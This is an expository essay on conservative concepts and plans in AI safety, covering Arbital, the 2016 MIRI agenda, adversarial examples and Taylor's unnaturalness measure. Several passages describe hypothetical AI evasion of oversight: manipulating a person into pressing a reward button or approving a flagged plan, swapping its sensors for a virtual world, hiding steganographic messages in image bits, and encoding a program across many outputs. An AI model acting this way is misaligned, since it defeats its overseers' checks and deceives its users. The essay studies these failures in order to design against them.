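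This is why Yudkowsky wanted to draw the boundary around the causes of the images. Taylor and colleagues explored what this might involve under a separate heading, generalizable environmental goals. In their example, a system has learned to put food in a room using readings from a camera, a scale, and a button that a person presses when there is food. In state A, there is a real sandwich in the room. In state B, a printed picture of a sandwich is in front of the camera, a rock of the same weight is on the scale, and the system has tricked the person into pressing the button. The readings are the same in both states.

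Their tentative solution compares states of the world. Let G be a state that definitely includes a sandwich, for example because the system watched a person put one in the room. A function φ reduces the full description of a state to a short list of numbers, and the system values a state S at

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²,

which is higher the closer φ(S) is to φ(G). The system will prefer A to B only if φ separates them. Taylor and colleagues suggested choosing a φ that helps to predict future observations. If the camera moved, it would reveal the printed picture in B but would still show a sandwich in A, so φ would probably give the two states different values.

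Taylor and colleagues then considered a state C, in which the system has disconnected its sensors and plugged in a virtual world that it programmed to contain a sandwich. Whatever the system does next, it will observe the same things as in A, so φ(C) may equal φ(A). But in C′, the state just before it entered the virtual world, the system could still have turned back and seen that there was no sandwich. Since C′ allows different observations from A, φ(C′) should be far from φ(A). They proposed restricting φ to features that change slowly, so that φ(C) has to stay near φ(C′). If φ(C′) is 5 units from φ(A), and φ can move by at most 1 unit per step, then φ(C) is at least 4 units from φ(A). They thought this plausible but in need of more work. A limit on each step would still allow gradual drift, and after five steps in the virtual world φ could reach φ(A).

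An image also has several causes, including the object, the lighting and the person who put the object there. On Arbital, Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with two users who teach a system about strawberries. One holds objects up to a camera, and the other presses a button for each strawberry. "Strawberries" fits all the training cases, but so does "events that make the second user press the button". A system that learned the second concept might look for other ways to get the button pressed, such as psychological manipulation. Yudkowsky suggested requiring the concept to relate the object to the button in the system's causal model without going through the second user.

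Even a system that focuses on the right object has to infer properties it has never observed. For example, its camera did not record anyone testing the five burritos for ricin. The system can include "no ricin" in its concept only if it believes the five burritos had none, perhaps because it knows that people eat such burritos and stay healthy. How narrow its concept is therefore depends on how much it knows about its examples.

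### Conservative plans

A system can also make an ordinary burrito in a dangerous way. Arbital therefore pairs conservative concepts with conservative plans, whose steps resemble the ways people have usually achieved the goal or plans that users have already approved. For a burrito, this means buying ingredients and cooking them instead of building nanomachines to assemble it. In a video game example, the system watches human players run around and then has to move a box to the end of a room with a character that can fly. A conservative plan would keep the character on the ground, as the human players did.

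Yudkowsky wanted this to be a second line of defence in case another safety measure failed, and did not intend it to cripple the system. Suppose the system that paints cars pink has an impact measure with a loophole that lets it turn all the matter it can reach into pink cars. Such a plan would probably include steps like taking stars apart for material. These steps are unlike anything in the approved plans, so a conservative planner would not carry them out automatically.

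Arbital's two standards, what usually happens and what users have approved, can conflict. Stealing food is common enough to count as a usual way of getting lunch, but a user is unlikely to have approved it. Approved plans are a safer guide, but there are far fewer of them, and a new task may not resemble any of them.

If assembling the burrito with a nanomachine had fewer side effects than any other plan, a system that avoided all unusual steps would have to choose a worse plan. Yudkowsky suggested that the system could instead flag the unusual step and ask the user to check it before acting. This keeps good but unusual plans available, but safety then depends on the user's judgement, whereas a system that avoids unusual steps needs no help from the user.

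Arbital mentions only "the standard problems with user checking", but the 2016 agenda explains several of them under informed oversight. Taylor and colleagues noted that some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect, even when the person checking is more intelligent than the system. A system that writes novels could plagiarize one and reword it, and the reader would need to find the original to notice. Their stricter example is a system that draws pictures of cats and hides encrypted messages to a third party in the least significant bits of the image, which would otherwise be random. A checker without the third party's private key has no effective way to tell these pictures from innocent ones.

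A flag shows the user which step is unusual, but not what is wrong with it. A user who sees that the system plans to build a nanomachine may not be able to tell whether the design is dangerous. Taylor also warned in her talk that a system much smarter than a person might manipulate or coerce that person into giving a bad result a high score. If the system looks for plans that users will approve, it could also manipulate them into approving a flagged step.

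### Smiles from heroin

Yudkowsky gave an example on Arbital of a case that conservatism does not fix. He wrote that a system with a conservative concept of a smile and a conservative planner might produce smiles by giving people existing drugs such as heroin instead of inventing new ones, and might breed people through pregnancy instead of building living heads with nanotechnology. He considered this significantly closer to the intended goal than molecular smiley faces, but not a solution to aligning AI with human values.

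A conservative concept could exclude heroin by the same reasoning as in the burrito example. If none of the smiling people in the training set had taken heroin, they share the property "no heroin in the blood", just as the burritos share "no ricin". Heroin remains possible in Yudkowsky's example because the planner compares its steps with all the ways smiles already come about in the world, including drugs. A planner that allowed only the causes present in the training examples would reject heroin, but it would also reject a new kind of joke.

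Flagging might not catch the heroin plan either. People already take the drug, so a single dose is not an unusual step. Giving it to everyone on Earth would be extremely unusual, but a planner that examined one step at a time would miss this. To catch it, the planner would have to compare whole plans, including their scale, with what has happened before. If it did flag the plan, user checking should work well, because people need no expertise to see what is wrong.

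Hibbard's 2003 answer works better against heroin than against a new drug. He expected an intelligent machine to predict long-term happiness and to connect addiction with unhappiness. Such a machine might reject heroin because the misery that follows its use would count against the smiles. It would have no such reason to reject a new drug that kept people smiling without those after-effects. A conservative planner would reject that drug because it is new, but could not reject heroin on the same ground.

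In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) later acknowledged that his proposed AI, rewarded for human satisfaction, would change people to make them easier to satisfy. He still denied that it would produce smiley faces, but he considered that dispute moot given the real error. A conservative concept of a person would exclude drastic changes, such as a redesigned brain, but a conservative planner could still make people easier to satisfy by ordinary means, such as bringing up children to expect very little.

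The 2016 agenda by Taylor and colleagues describes a similar case, in which a system wrongly becomes confident that people ultimately value the sensation of pleasure, and might then try to put as many people as possible on opiates. A person on opiates would be a typical instance of that wrong goal rather than an edge case. Conservatism keeps a system close to its examples, so it helps when the examples show what the user wants. Five good burritos do this fairly well, but smiling faces are only a sign of the happiness that Hibbard wanted machines to value.

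## The methods the 2016 agenda considered and where each fails

Even when the examples show what the user wants, a system needs a procedure for staying close to them. Taylor and colleagues considered seven such procedures in the 2016 agenda, all based on existing machine-learning techniques. They did not think any of them solved the problem as it stood, although some could partly make up for the weaknesses of others.

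### Making what a classifier accepts most confidently

The naive approach is to train a classifier and make whatever it scores highest. This is attractive because classifiers learn many categories accurately, and good algorithms exist for finding an input that gives a function a high value.

A classifier with only two inputs is enough to show how the procedure fails. Suppose each object has two measurements, x₁ and x₂, which can be any number. The positive examples lie near (10, 10) and the negative ones near (0, 0). Training could produce the classifier

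f(x₁, x₂) = σ(x₁ + x₂ − 10),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. An object at (10, 10) gets σ(10), about 0.99995, and one at (0, 0) gets σ(−10), about 0.00005, so the classifier sorts its training examples almost perfectly. But the point (100, −50) gets σ(40), which falls short of 1 by less than one part in 10¹⁷. This point is about 108 units away from the positive examples and scores higher than any of them. There is no highest score either, because increasing x₁ or x₂ always raises it, so a system will go as far out as its search allows.

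In this case f(x) depends only on how far a point lies from the line x₁ + x₂ = 10 and on which side, though people read it as a probability. If an object resembles the training examples, being far on the positive side is good evidence that it is an instance of the concept. But the training data contain no evidence about objects with a large x₁ and a negative x₂.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) tried the naive procedure on image classifiers. They started with random images, altered them at random, and kept the changes that raised the classifier's confidence in some category. One of their networks classified handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.94%. After 200 rounds, the search had produced images that this network classified as digits with a median confidence of 99.99%, though people could not recognize any digit in them.

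A network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories was harder to fool with noise, and its median confidence was about 22% after 20,000 rounds of search. When Nguyen and colleagues searched among regular patterns instead, median confidence reached 88% after 5,000 rounds. Many of the patterns contained some feature of the category, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball. An image needed only the features that distinguish baseballs from the other 999 categories, so it could lack the other features of a baseball.

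### Adding adversarial examples to the training set

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier misclassify it. Designers can search for such inputs, label them correctly, and retrain the classifier with them added to the training set. This is promising because it supplies negative examples that the original training set lacked and targets the errors that a search for the highest score would exploit.

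In the two-measurement example, the designers would add (100, −50) as a negative example. Retraining could then produce σ(2x₂ − 10), which gives (10, 10) and (0, 0) the same scores as before and gives (100, −50) a score of almost zero. But it gives (−50, 100) a score of σ(190), which is almost 1. If the designers add that point as a negative too, no classifier of this form can fit all the examples, because (10, 10) lies inside the triangle formed by the three negatives and no straight line can separate it from all of them.

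A more flexible classifier could draw a closed curve around the positive examples. But the number of points needed to surround an example grows with the number of measurements. It takes at least three points in two dimensions and n + 1 in n dimensions, so a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, which consists of 196,608 numbers, would need at least 196,609.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested this remedy. They put their fooling images in a new category, retrained the network and repeated the search. Each retrained digit network learned to recognize the old fooling images, but the search still found new ones that fooled it, even after many rounds. Taylor and colleagues mentioned the same difficulty and added that somebody has to label the strange objects correctly. People may find this hard, and they may not agree on how to label a true edge case such as a 2-millimetre screwdriver.

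Most research since then has studied a narrower problem, in which an attacker can change a real image only slightly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust classifier on a leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 75.28% when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes even this narrower problem as largely unsolved.

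Training against small changes also helps with searches that can make larger ones. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) explain in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* that maximizing a category's score on an ordinary network usually produces a grainy version of the starting image, while doing so on an adversarially trained network produces images that look strikingly like the category. A commenter on Arbital had guessed that adversarial training might lead to more conservative boundaries, and this result is some evidence for that guess.

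Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, went further and trained a classifier to reject images that a search for its own high scores had just produced. After this training, the same search produced realistic photographs, of better quality than those from some strong diffusion models, a widely used kind of image generator. By their analysis, though, the training teaches a network which images could belong to the data but not how common each kind is. A system trained this way would therefore have no reason to prefer an ordinary instance to a rare one.

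### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Users can also demonstrate what they want. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches a person act and looks for a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, that would make the person's choices close to the best available. The system then optimizes that function. By 2016 the approach had worked well in robotics, including for autonomous helicopters that flew as well as a human pilot could fly them.

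Taylor and colleagues expected learning a reward from demonstrations to run into some of the same difficulties as classifiers. By default, the system still learns a simple way of separating good outcomes from bad ones, and maximizing the learned reward leads towards edge cases. Suppose it watches a cook who always picks the larger of two sandwiches, and every sandwich weighs between 100 and 300 grams. All the cook's choices fit a reward equal to the weight, but they also fit a reward that rises until 400 grams and then falls. The first would make the system produce the heaviest sandwich it can, and the second would make it stop at 400 grams. The system can't tell from the demonstrations which reward is right, because the cook never had to choose between a 400-gram sandwich and a heavier one.

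In their discussion of imitating people, Taylor and colleagues also questioned the assumption that a person's behaviour optimizes a reward function, since people are often irrational, ill-informed or incompetent. If a cook regularly burns the toast through carelessness, a system that treats the cook's behaviour as nearly optimal may assign a high reward to burnt toast.

### Training a maker against a critic

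Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks in 2014, in which two programs train against each other. The agenda calls them the actor and the critic. The actor makes objects, and the critic receives a mixture of these objects and real examples. The critic is trained to tell them apart, while the actor is trained to make objects that the critic classifies as real.

Suppose the mixture is half real and half made. Let p(x) be the probability of an object x among the real examples, and q(x) its probability among the actor's products. The best possible critic judges x to be real with probability

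D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

In the two-measurement example, no real object is near (100, −50), so p is zero there. As soon as the actor makes that object, the best critic scores it 0. The method is attractive because the critic's negative examples are whatever the actor currently makes, so nobody has to guess in advance which strange objects a search will find. If the actor succeeds completely, p equals q everywhere and the best critic scores every object ½.

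Taylor and colleagues doubted that an actor could get that far on complex tasks, because a system may be much better at telling objects apart than at making them precisely. In their example, the system lacks the exact shades of paint used on the training screwdrivers. Suppose every real screwdriver has a bright red handle and the system has only a slightly darker red. Then p(x) is zero for everything the system can make, and the best critic scores all of it 0. A good screwdriver in the darker red scores no better than a tiny one in the same paint, so the critic's score no longer helps the actor improve.

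A less precise critic would ignore the paint, but it might also ignore something important. Taylor and colleagues discussed this risk for a program that learns to answer questions as a person would. If its critic can judge grammar but not content, the program will learn to give grammatical answers that may be wrong. In the talk that MIRI published, Taylor asked whether the critic has to be smarter than the actor, and by how much, since a smarter actor could do strange things that are too subtle for the critic to notice. The paint example suggests that intelligence is only part of the question. The critic should respond only to differences that matter to the user, and competing with the actor does not teach it which differences those are.

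Adversarial training now works well on images. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) improved the best score for generating a picture in a single step from 3.43 to 2.18. The score measures how far the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones, and 0 is a perfect match. But a program can set each pixel to the exact value required, so progress on images does not address the missing paint.

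### Anomaly detection

An anomaly detector learns what ordinary objects are like and scores how unusual each new object is. Taylor and colleagues thought a good detector would be a useful addition to many of the other methods, but did not present it as a solution on its own. A system could search for the best object as before, but discard any candidate the detector scores as too unusual.

Suppose the positive examples in the two-measurement case vary around (10, 10) with a standard deviation of 1 in each measurement, and the detector rejects anything more than 3 units from the centre. This excludes (100, −50). The highest-scoring remaining point is about (12.1, 12.1), which is unusual but not bizarre. The system still picks a point at the edge of what the detector allows, but that edge is now close to the examples.

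This simple detector works less well on objects with many measurements. Given 10,000 independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, an ordinary object lies about 100 units from the centre, because many small deviations add up (√10,000 = 100). So the detector has to allow distances of a little over 100. An object that is exactly average in 9,999 measurements and 99 standard deviations off in the last one will pass. Similarly, a burrito with a trace of botulinum toxin is almost identical to a safe one. Checking each measurement separately would catch the object with one extreme value, but would miss odd combinations of ordinary values, such as a thick blade in a thin handle.

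### Matching on a few important features

Dimensionality reduction is a way to avoid requiring the exact paint used in the examples. The system first reduces each example's description to a short list of important features, then generates new objects that resemble the examples only in those features. If the list leaves out the exact shade of red, the system no longer penalizes a screwdriver for having a darker handle.

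One tool for finding such features is an autoencoder, a network made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses the description of an object to a few numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the description from them. Training adjusts both until the rebuilt descriptions of the examples are close to the originals.

Taylor and colleagues were not sure this would prevent edge cases, because the autoencoder may have its own adversarial examples, strange objects whose features match those of the training examples. Suppose the positive examples lie on the line from (8, 8) to (12, 12). The sum x₁ + x₂ is enough to reconstruct each of them, so the encoder may keep only that number. But (100, −80) and (10, 10) both sum to 20, so a system that looks for objects with the right sum will accept both. A realistic encoder that reduces 10,000 measurements to 20 features allows many more such coincidences.

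Taylor and colleagues suggested that anomaly detection might help here, and in this example it does. The decoder turns the number 20 back into (10, 10), which is about 127 units from (100, −80), and the large error shows that something is wrong. However, the decoder would also rebuild a dark red handle as a bright red one, so the detector has to tolerate some error, or the missing paint becomes a problem again. A detector that tolerates that much error may also miss a trace of poison.

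Researchers who train image generators to match chosen features have a similar concern. *AdvFD* (2026) trains generators to match real photographs in the features that three networks extract and in features that an adversarial critic learns. It then measures the match with three other networks not used in training. This can expose a generator that matches only the chosen features, if the additional networks respond to what it got wrong.

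The agenda's practical proposal for this approach was to combine modern dimensionality reduction with anomaly detection, look for the limits of the resulting system, and try to fix them.

### Accepting only unambiguous cases

The remaining proposal is to accept only unambiguously positive instances. This connects conservative concepts to inductive ambiguity, because the learner must be able to tell when a case is ambiguous.

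"Knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning offers a strict guarantee. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learner that starts with a set H of hypotheses, each of which gives an answer for every possible object. Objects then arrive one at a time, possibly in the least helpful order. For each object, the learner must either give an answer within a margin ε of the truth or say "I don't know", in which case it observes the answer. A single wrong answer makes the run a failure, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of times the learner can say "I don't know" must also be limited, since otherwise it could always say that.

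If H is finite and the observed answers contain no errors, a simple rule satisfies these conditions. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits all the answers so far. If the remaining hypotheses agree about an object, it gives their shared answer, and if they disagree, it says "I don't know". Each answer observed after an "I don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner says "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times.

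Li and colleagues gave the example of a bar with n regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another customer, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner must predict whether a given group will fight, without knowing who these two are. There are n(n − 1) possible pairs, so with ten customers the learner says "I don't know" at most 89 times, although the customers can form 1,024 different groups.

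The rule also works on Yudkowsky's guessing game. All four candidate rules in the game (all odd numbers, odd numbers from 3 to 19, primes from 3 to 19, and the exact list) fit the seven answers. The only numbers that all four accept are 3, 5, 13 and 19, so at first the system can't produce anything new. If it asks about 7 and the user says yes, the exact list is ruled out. The other three rules all accept 11 and 17, so the system can now produce either without asking, but it would still have to ask about 9 or 97. This is close to what Yudkowsky wanted from a conservative concept.

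The method works because H contains only four sensible rules. If H contained every possible rule, the learner could never accept a number it had not asked about, because some surviving rules would accept that number and others would reject it. The unambiguous concept would then always be the minimal one. The designers' choice of H therefore determines how conservative the concept will be.

The guarantee also depends on realizability, the assumption that the true hypothesis is in H. If the true hypothesis is missing, all the surviving hypotheses can agree on a wrong answer, as they would about 97 if H contained only "all odd numbers" and "all primes". In the KWIK setting, the learner observes the right answer only after saying "I don't know", so it would not discover its mistake. In her talk, Taylor considered the assumption unrealistic because a learner's hypotheses have to fit inside the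 learner, and the actual universe doesn't fit.

Taylor described work at MIRI on a weaker assumption. The learner begins with a probability distribution Q over the possible ways of labelling all objects, while P is the unknown true distribution. Q can be wrong, as long as it gives every labelling f at least a fixed fraction of its true probability:

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k.

The learner should then do almost as well as if it had known P. Taylor reported that initial results were promising in some cases, but the work was unfinished.

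A learner that may never be wrong can also need a very large number of answers. Li and colleagues discuss concepts defined by a list of yes-or-no features that an object must have or lack. With n features, a KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times, which is about a million for 40 features. A learner that answers "no" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, or 41 in the same case. It errs only by rejecting good objects, which a system that makes things can tolerate. For concepts of this kind, a cautious maker therefore needs far less information than a learner that has to be right about every object.

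Some statistical methods require less of the learner, but Taylor and colleagues found their guarantees too weak. Conformal prediction, for example, can give a set of plausible labels that contains the right one about 95% of the time, which is not good enough if a single error could be a disaster.

Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* suggests using conservatism to find ambiguities, the reverse of the agenda's suggestion to define conservative concepts using ambiguity. If a learner can draw a much narrower and only slightly more complicated boundary around the same examples, the user may have meant the narrower one. It also suggests generating random instances of the learned concept and testing whether a program can tell them from the real positive examples. In the guessing game, 80% of the odd numbers up to 100 are greater than 19, but none of the user's positive examples are, which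 suggests that "odd" leaves something out.

Both ideas are reasonable, but together they are circular if ambiguous cases are defined as those a more conservative concept would exclude. To avoid this, researchers would need a separate way to measure how far a new object departs from the examples.

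## Measuring how unnatural a new instance is

Jessica Taylor proposed such a measure in 2015, in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*. It compares the probability that a system makes a given object to the probability that the ordinary process behind the examples would have made it. If the system is far more likely to make the object, that is a reason for suspicion, even if nobody can say what is wrong with the object.

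### The nanofactory

Taylor imagined a system that makes burritos with a nanofactory, a machine that builds objects atom by atom. Each training example is a file that specifies the exact arrangement of atoms in one real burrito, and there are no negative examples. The system has to make burritos that are similar, but not necessarily identical, to the training burritos.

Taylor assumed the system had a hypercomputer, an imaginary computer without the usual limits on computation. The system can then use a variant of Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every program that could have generated the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. This produces a probability distribution b over burrito files, which serves as the base distribution. If b matches the process that produced the training burritos, printing a file picked at random from b should be much like getting another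 burrito in the usual way.

But the nanofactory may be unable to print every file, or the user may want only high-quality burritos. Let F be the set of files that remain, which Taylor called the feasible set. The obvious solution is to draw files from b until one is in F. The resulting distribution, written b|F, gives zero probability to files outside F and keeps the relative probabilities of files in F the same.

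Taylor warned that this may be dangerous. Solomonoff induction gives every file a nonzero probability, so b assigns a tiny probability to burritos that contain microscopic hostile AI systems. If those are the only burritos the factory can print, the system will certainly print one.

A commenter on the post explained why a user might restrict the system. Someone who asks an AI with superhuman engineering skills for a burrito would prefer it to use boring methods, such as farm and kitchen robots, rather than nanotechnology. But "don't make any nanotech" is hard to specify without examples, and nobody could list all the similar inventions that should also be off limits. The user might therefore limit what the system can do, and these limits determine the feasible set F. F is then unlikely to contain an exact copy of any training burrito, since copying one atom by atom would itself take nanotechnology.

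b would still be necessary if we measured physical distance from the examples. The same commenter pointed out that the vast majority of atomic arrangements closer to the first training burrito than to any other would be toxic. A later discussion, under the post *Communicating concepts in value learning*, reached a similar conclusion about negative examples. A burrito containing one self-replicating nanobot would be closer to the good burritos than to the bad ones, because no example contains nanobots and it resembles the good ones in every other way. Taylor's approach relies on ordinary burritos being safe, so b only has to describe which burritos ordinarily occur.

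### Bits of unnaturalness

Taylor defined the bits of unnaturalness of F as

−log₂ P_b(B ∈ F),

where B is a random burrito drawn from b. If half of all ordinary burritos are feasible, F has 1 bit of unnaturalness. If only one in 1,024 is feasible, it has 10 bits, and a system that draws from b will go through 1,024 burritos on average before it finds one it can print. Taylor reasoned that if this number is low, natural processes had a fair chance of producing a feasible burrito anyway. She thought that even a one-in-a-million burrito, which corresponds to about 20 bits, was unlikely to be dangerous.

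The second definition covers a system that chooses its burritos in any other way. Let d(B) be the probability that the system makes burrito B. The bits of unnaturalness of d are

max log₂(d(B)/b(B)),

where the maximum is over all the burritos the system might make. When d is b|F, every feasible burrito is 1/P_b(B ∈ F) times as likely as it was under b, so the two definitions agree. (The formula in Taylor's post has an extra minus sign, which must be a slip, because with it they would not agree.)

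Taking the maximum makes the measure strict. Suppose a system draws from b 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time makes one particular poisoned burrito whose probability under b is 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. The system makes this burrito about 10 billion times as often as b would, so the measure is about 33 bits. The more common Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm over everything the system makes, and is only about 0.3 bits because the poisoned burrito is about 1% of the output. A commenter on Taylor's post noticed this difference and thought the maximum would be harder to hack.

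*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) treats both quantities as members of one family, the Rényi divergences, and shows that all members give the same value when one distribution is a restricted version of the other. An average would therefore also give 10 bits for b|F, and the choice of the maximum matters only for systems that pick their burritos in some other way. Differential privacy, a standard for protecting people whose data go into a computation, limits the same worst-case quantity, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) explains. It requires that changing one person's record not make any output more than a fixed factor more likely.

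### A limit on the expected cost

Taylor derived a guarantee from the definition. Let c(B) be the cost of burrito B, meaning any kind of harm expressed as a number that is never negative. If d has k bits of unnaturalness, then d(B) ≤ 2ᵏ b(B) for every burrito. Multiplying both sides by c(B) preserves the inequality, because c(B) is never negative. Adding up over all burritos then gives

E_d[c] = Σ d(B) c(B) ≤ Σ 2ᵏ b(B) c(B) = 2ᵏ E_b[c].

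The expected cost of the system's burritos is therefore at most 2ᵏ times that of ordinary ones. If the feasible set has probability 1/1024, the factor is 1,024.

The bound holds for every cost function at once, so the user does not have to list the dangers. Any poison that is rare enough in ordinary burritos must also be rare in the system's burritos. Quantilizers, agents that pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of a base distribution, satisfy the same bound.

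The guarantee is more reassuring the rarer the harm was to begin with. Suppose one ordinary burrito in 100 million would kill the person who eats it. At 10 bits, the system's burritos could kill at most one person in about 98,000. At 20 bits the limit is one in 95, which is unsafe, so Taylor's remark about one-in-a-million burritos holds only for much rarer harms. A burrito with a hostile AI inside might be that rare. If its probability under b is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the system would produce one with probability at most 2⁻⁸⁰ at 20 bits.

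These are worst cases, in which the feasible set contains all the deadly burritos. If it contains none of them, the system's burritos are safer than ordinary ones. The bound covers only harms that depend on the finished burrito. If a nanofactory got out of control while printing a normal burrito, c(B) would not include the damage.

### Harmless novelty

Taylor's first concern was that many unnatural burritos are harmless. Every new way of making burritos produces some that the older methods were unlikely to produce. A system with a strict limit on unnaturalness would have to make burritos that look almost exactly like natural ones, and could be left unable to act.

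The rice in a burrito is enough to cause this. Suppose a burrito contains 300 grains, whose lengths vary independently, and half of all ordinary grains are longer than 6 millimetres. If every grain from the nanofactory is longer than 6 millimetres, each one contributes 1 bit. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the divergences of independent parts add up, so the burrito has 300 bits of unnaturalness. The bound then allows its expected harm to be about 10⁹⁰ times that of an ordinary burrito, although slightly longer rice hurts nobody. With a limit of 10 bits, the factory could control the length of only ten grains in this way. The critic that gave every screwdriver a score of zero because the paint was a darker red was too strict for a similar reason.

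Taylor saw no clear solution. Designers would need a way to decide which deviations from the base distribution are safe, and the measure was attractive because it did not require them to know this.

Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote MIRI's 2014 agenda, pointed out to Taylor that adding training burritos could increase the measured unnaturalness, even though the user adds them to show that more variety is acceptable. Suppose a user supplies 100 bean burritos, and the factory can print half of the burritos in the resulting b, so the measured unnaturalness is 1 bit. The user then adds 300 chicken burritos, none of which the factory can print. Bean burritos now make up a quarter of b, so the factory can print only one burrito in eight, and the measure rises to 3 bits. Taylor was not sure this was a problem, because the increase is small unless the user adds a great many examples (here, quadrupling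 the training set added 2 bits). Taylor also suggested raising the permitted number of bits as the training set grows.

A commenter suggested a measure that might be more tolerant. The system could make burritos with low information content given some good recipes, or draw from a distribution with low information content relative to b. The commenter argued that once a system can describe mediocre burritos, it needs little extra information to describe a fancy burrito but a lot to describe one full of nanobots.

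Taylor did not think this would work for individual burritos, because those with the least information would be small, cold and crystalline, like the ones that the size principle admits too easily. By a rough calculation, the exact state of a 300-gram burrito at room temperature takes on the order of 10²⁶ bits to specify, and cooling it by one degree reduces that by more than 10²³ bits. A nanobot whose design took a trillion bits would add far less than that, so a slightly colder burrito with a nanobot inside would count as simpler than a normal one.

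She considered the second version more promising. The system could represent b as a program that generates random burritos, and make only small changes to that program. The size of a change would depend on its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it. For this to work, somebody would have to find out how complex a change must be to produce dangerous burritos, and allow only simpler changes.

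This measure would accept the long rice, since "make every grain longer than 6 millimetres" is a very short change. But it would also accept "use twenty times as much salt", which is equally short. If the recipe calls for 3 grams, the resulting burrito contains 60 grams of salt, which could kill an adult. Taylor's original measure would reject that burrito if b made it rare enough. A system could apply both limits, but it would then reject the long rice again.

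### Butterfly effects

Another problem is butterfly effects, in which a tiny event eventually changes the course of history. Making one ordinary burrito could lead to a disaster decades later, so its expected cost may be enormous. It could also prevent a disaster, and Taylor assumed that the expected benefit is equally high, but the guarantee applies only to the cost.

Suppose half of all ordinary burritos eventually lead to a benefit worth 1,000 and the other half to a loss of 1,000. The expected benefit and expected loss are both 500, so they cancel out. A system that made only burritos from the bad half would make each of them twice as often as b does, which is 1 bit of unnaturalness. Its expected loss would double to 1,000, the most the bound allows, but its expected benefit would be zero, so the average outcome would fall from 0 to −1,000. A commenter made the same criticism of quantilizers,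 arguing that a limit on losses does not limit how much worse an agent can do overall than one that acts at random.

This requires a system that can identify which burritos are in the bad half. A factory that couldn't predict the distant consequences would pick from both halves about equally, and the good and bad effects would still cancel out. Taylor therefore hoped for a way to limit how far any computation of bounded size could exploit butterfly effects. She also mentioned false thermodynamic miracles as a possible way to interfere with these effects. This is a proposal for making an AI system plan as if some wildly improbable physical event were going to happen.

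A commenter proposed having the system predict the future twice, once assuming it makes a given burrito and once assuming it doesn't, and then measuring how much the predictions differ. A large difference means either that the burrito is dangerous or that the system can trace butterfly effects. The system can probably trace butterfly effects if many different burritos produce a large difference, but if only a few do, those are the ones to worry about. The test depends on honest predictions from the same system that makes the burritos.

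### Making more than one burrito

A bigger problem, in Taylor's view, is that a system may make many burritos. If it draws them independently, their bits of unnaturalness add up. Ten burritos with 2 bits each have 20 bits together, so the guarantee limits the batch's expected cost only to 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, times that of ten ordinary burritos.

The factor is this large only for harms that depend on the combination of burritos. If the total harm is just the sum of what each burrito does separately, then each does at most four times as much harm as an ordinary one, and the batch does at most four times as much as an ordinary batch. A large number of samples from d contains enough information to mostly work out what d is, and Taylor worried that d itself could contain a dangerous message that no single burrito would reveal.

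For example, suppose b consists of a million equally likely recipes, and cooks fold each burrito left or right with equal probability. The system always folds a given recipe the same way, left for a 0 and right for a 1, so that the million folds, in recipe order, encode a 125-kilobyte computer program. Every burrito it makes is ordinary and has 1 bit of unnaturalness, since it is twice as likely under the system as under b. But anyone who collected enough of the burritos could reconstruct the program and run it.

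Taylor suggested measuring the process that chooses d. Ordinary burritos come from many cooks, each with their own habits, so there is also a natural distribution over burrito distributions. The system would choose d by a process that is not too unnatural compared with picking a cook at random, then draw all its burritos from d. Passing two distributions through the same random procedure can't increase the divergence between them, a theorem that van Erven and Harremoës call data processing. Drawing a batch of burritos from d is such a procedure, so if the process that chooses d has 5 bits of unnaturalness, a batch of any size has at most 5 bits compared with batches from a randomly chosen cook. Encoding the program in the folds would exceed the limit, because hardly any cook would have that exact set of habits.

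To use this measure, the system would have to learn how cooks differ, so it would need example burritos sorted by cook. The measure would also tend to count new methods as unnatural, because a nanofactory would make burritos in ways that no cook does. Taylor thought it might be possible to apply such measures throughout an AI system and get guarantees about the whole system. She noted that Yudkowsky had mentioned something similar, but she had not worked out the idea.

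### The radioactive burrito

These guarantees all compare the system with b, so they are only as good as b. *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* (Armstrong, 2017) describes a case in which biased examples make a dangerous burrito look more natural than a normal one.

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety, gave an example he called "obviously contrived". A distant gamma-ray burst showers the Earth with cosmic rays, raising the level of carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, throughout the food chain. All the training burritos come from this period, so b includes a high level of carbon-14 as a feature of burritos. By the time the system has to make its own, the extra radiation has faded, and no ordinary burrito matches b any more. Armstrong concluded that the feasible set was infinitely unnatural. In Taylor's version, b never gives a file zero probability, so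 the measure of unnaturalness would be finite, though it might be very large.

The designers then try to help by giving the system more options. Bits of the tin foil around the training burritos sometimes got into the food, so b allows for some metal. The system can now fill its burritos with metal nanomachines that remove some of the ordinary carbon-12 atoms. This raises the proportion of carbon-14 to the level in the examples, so the measured unnaturalness falls.

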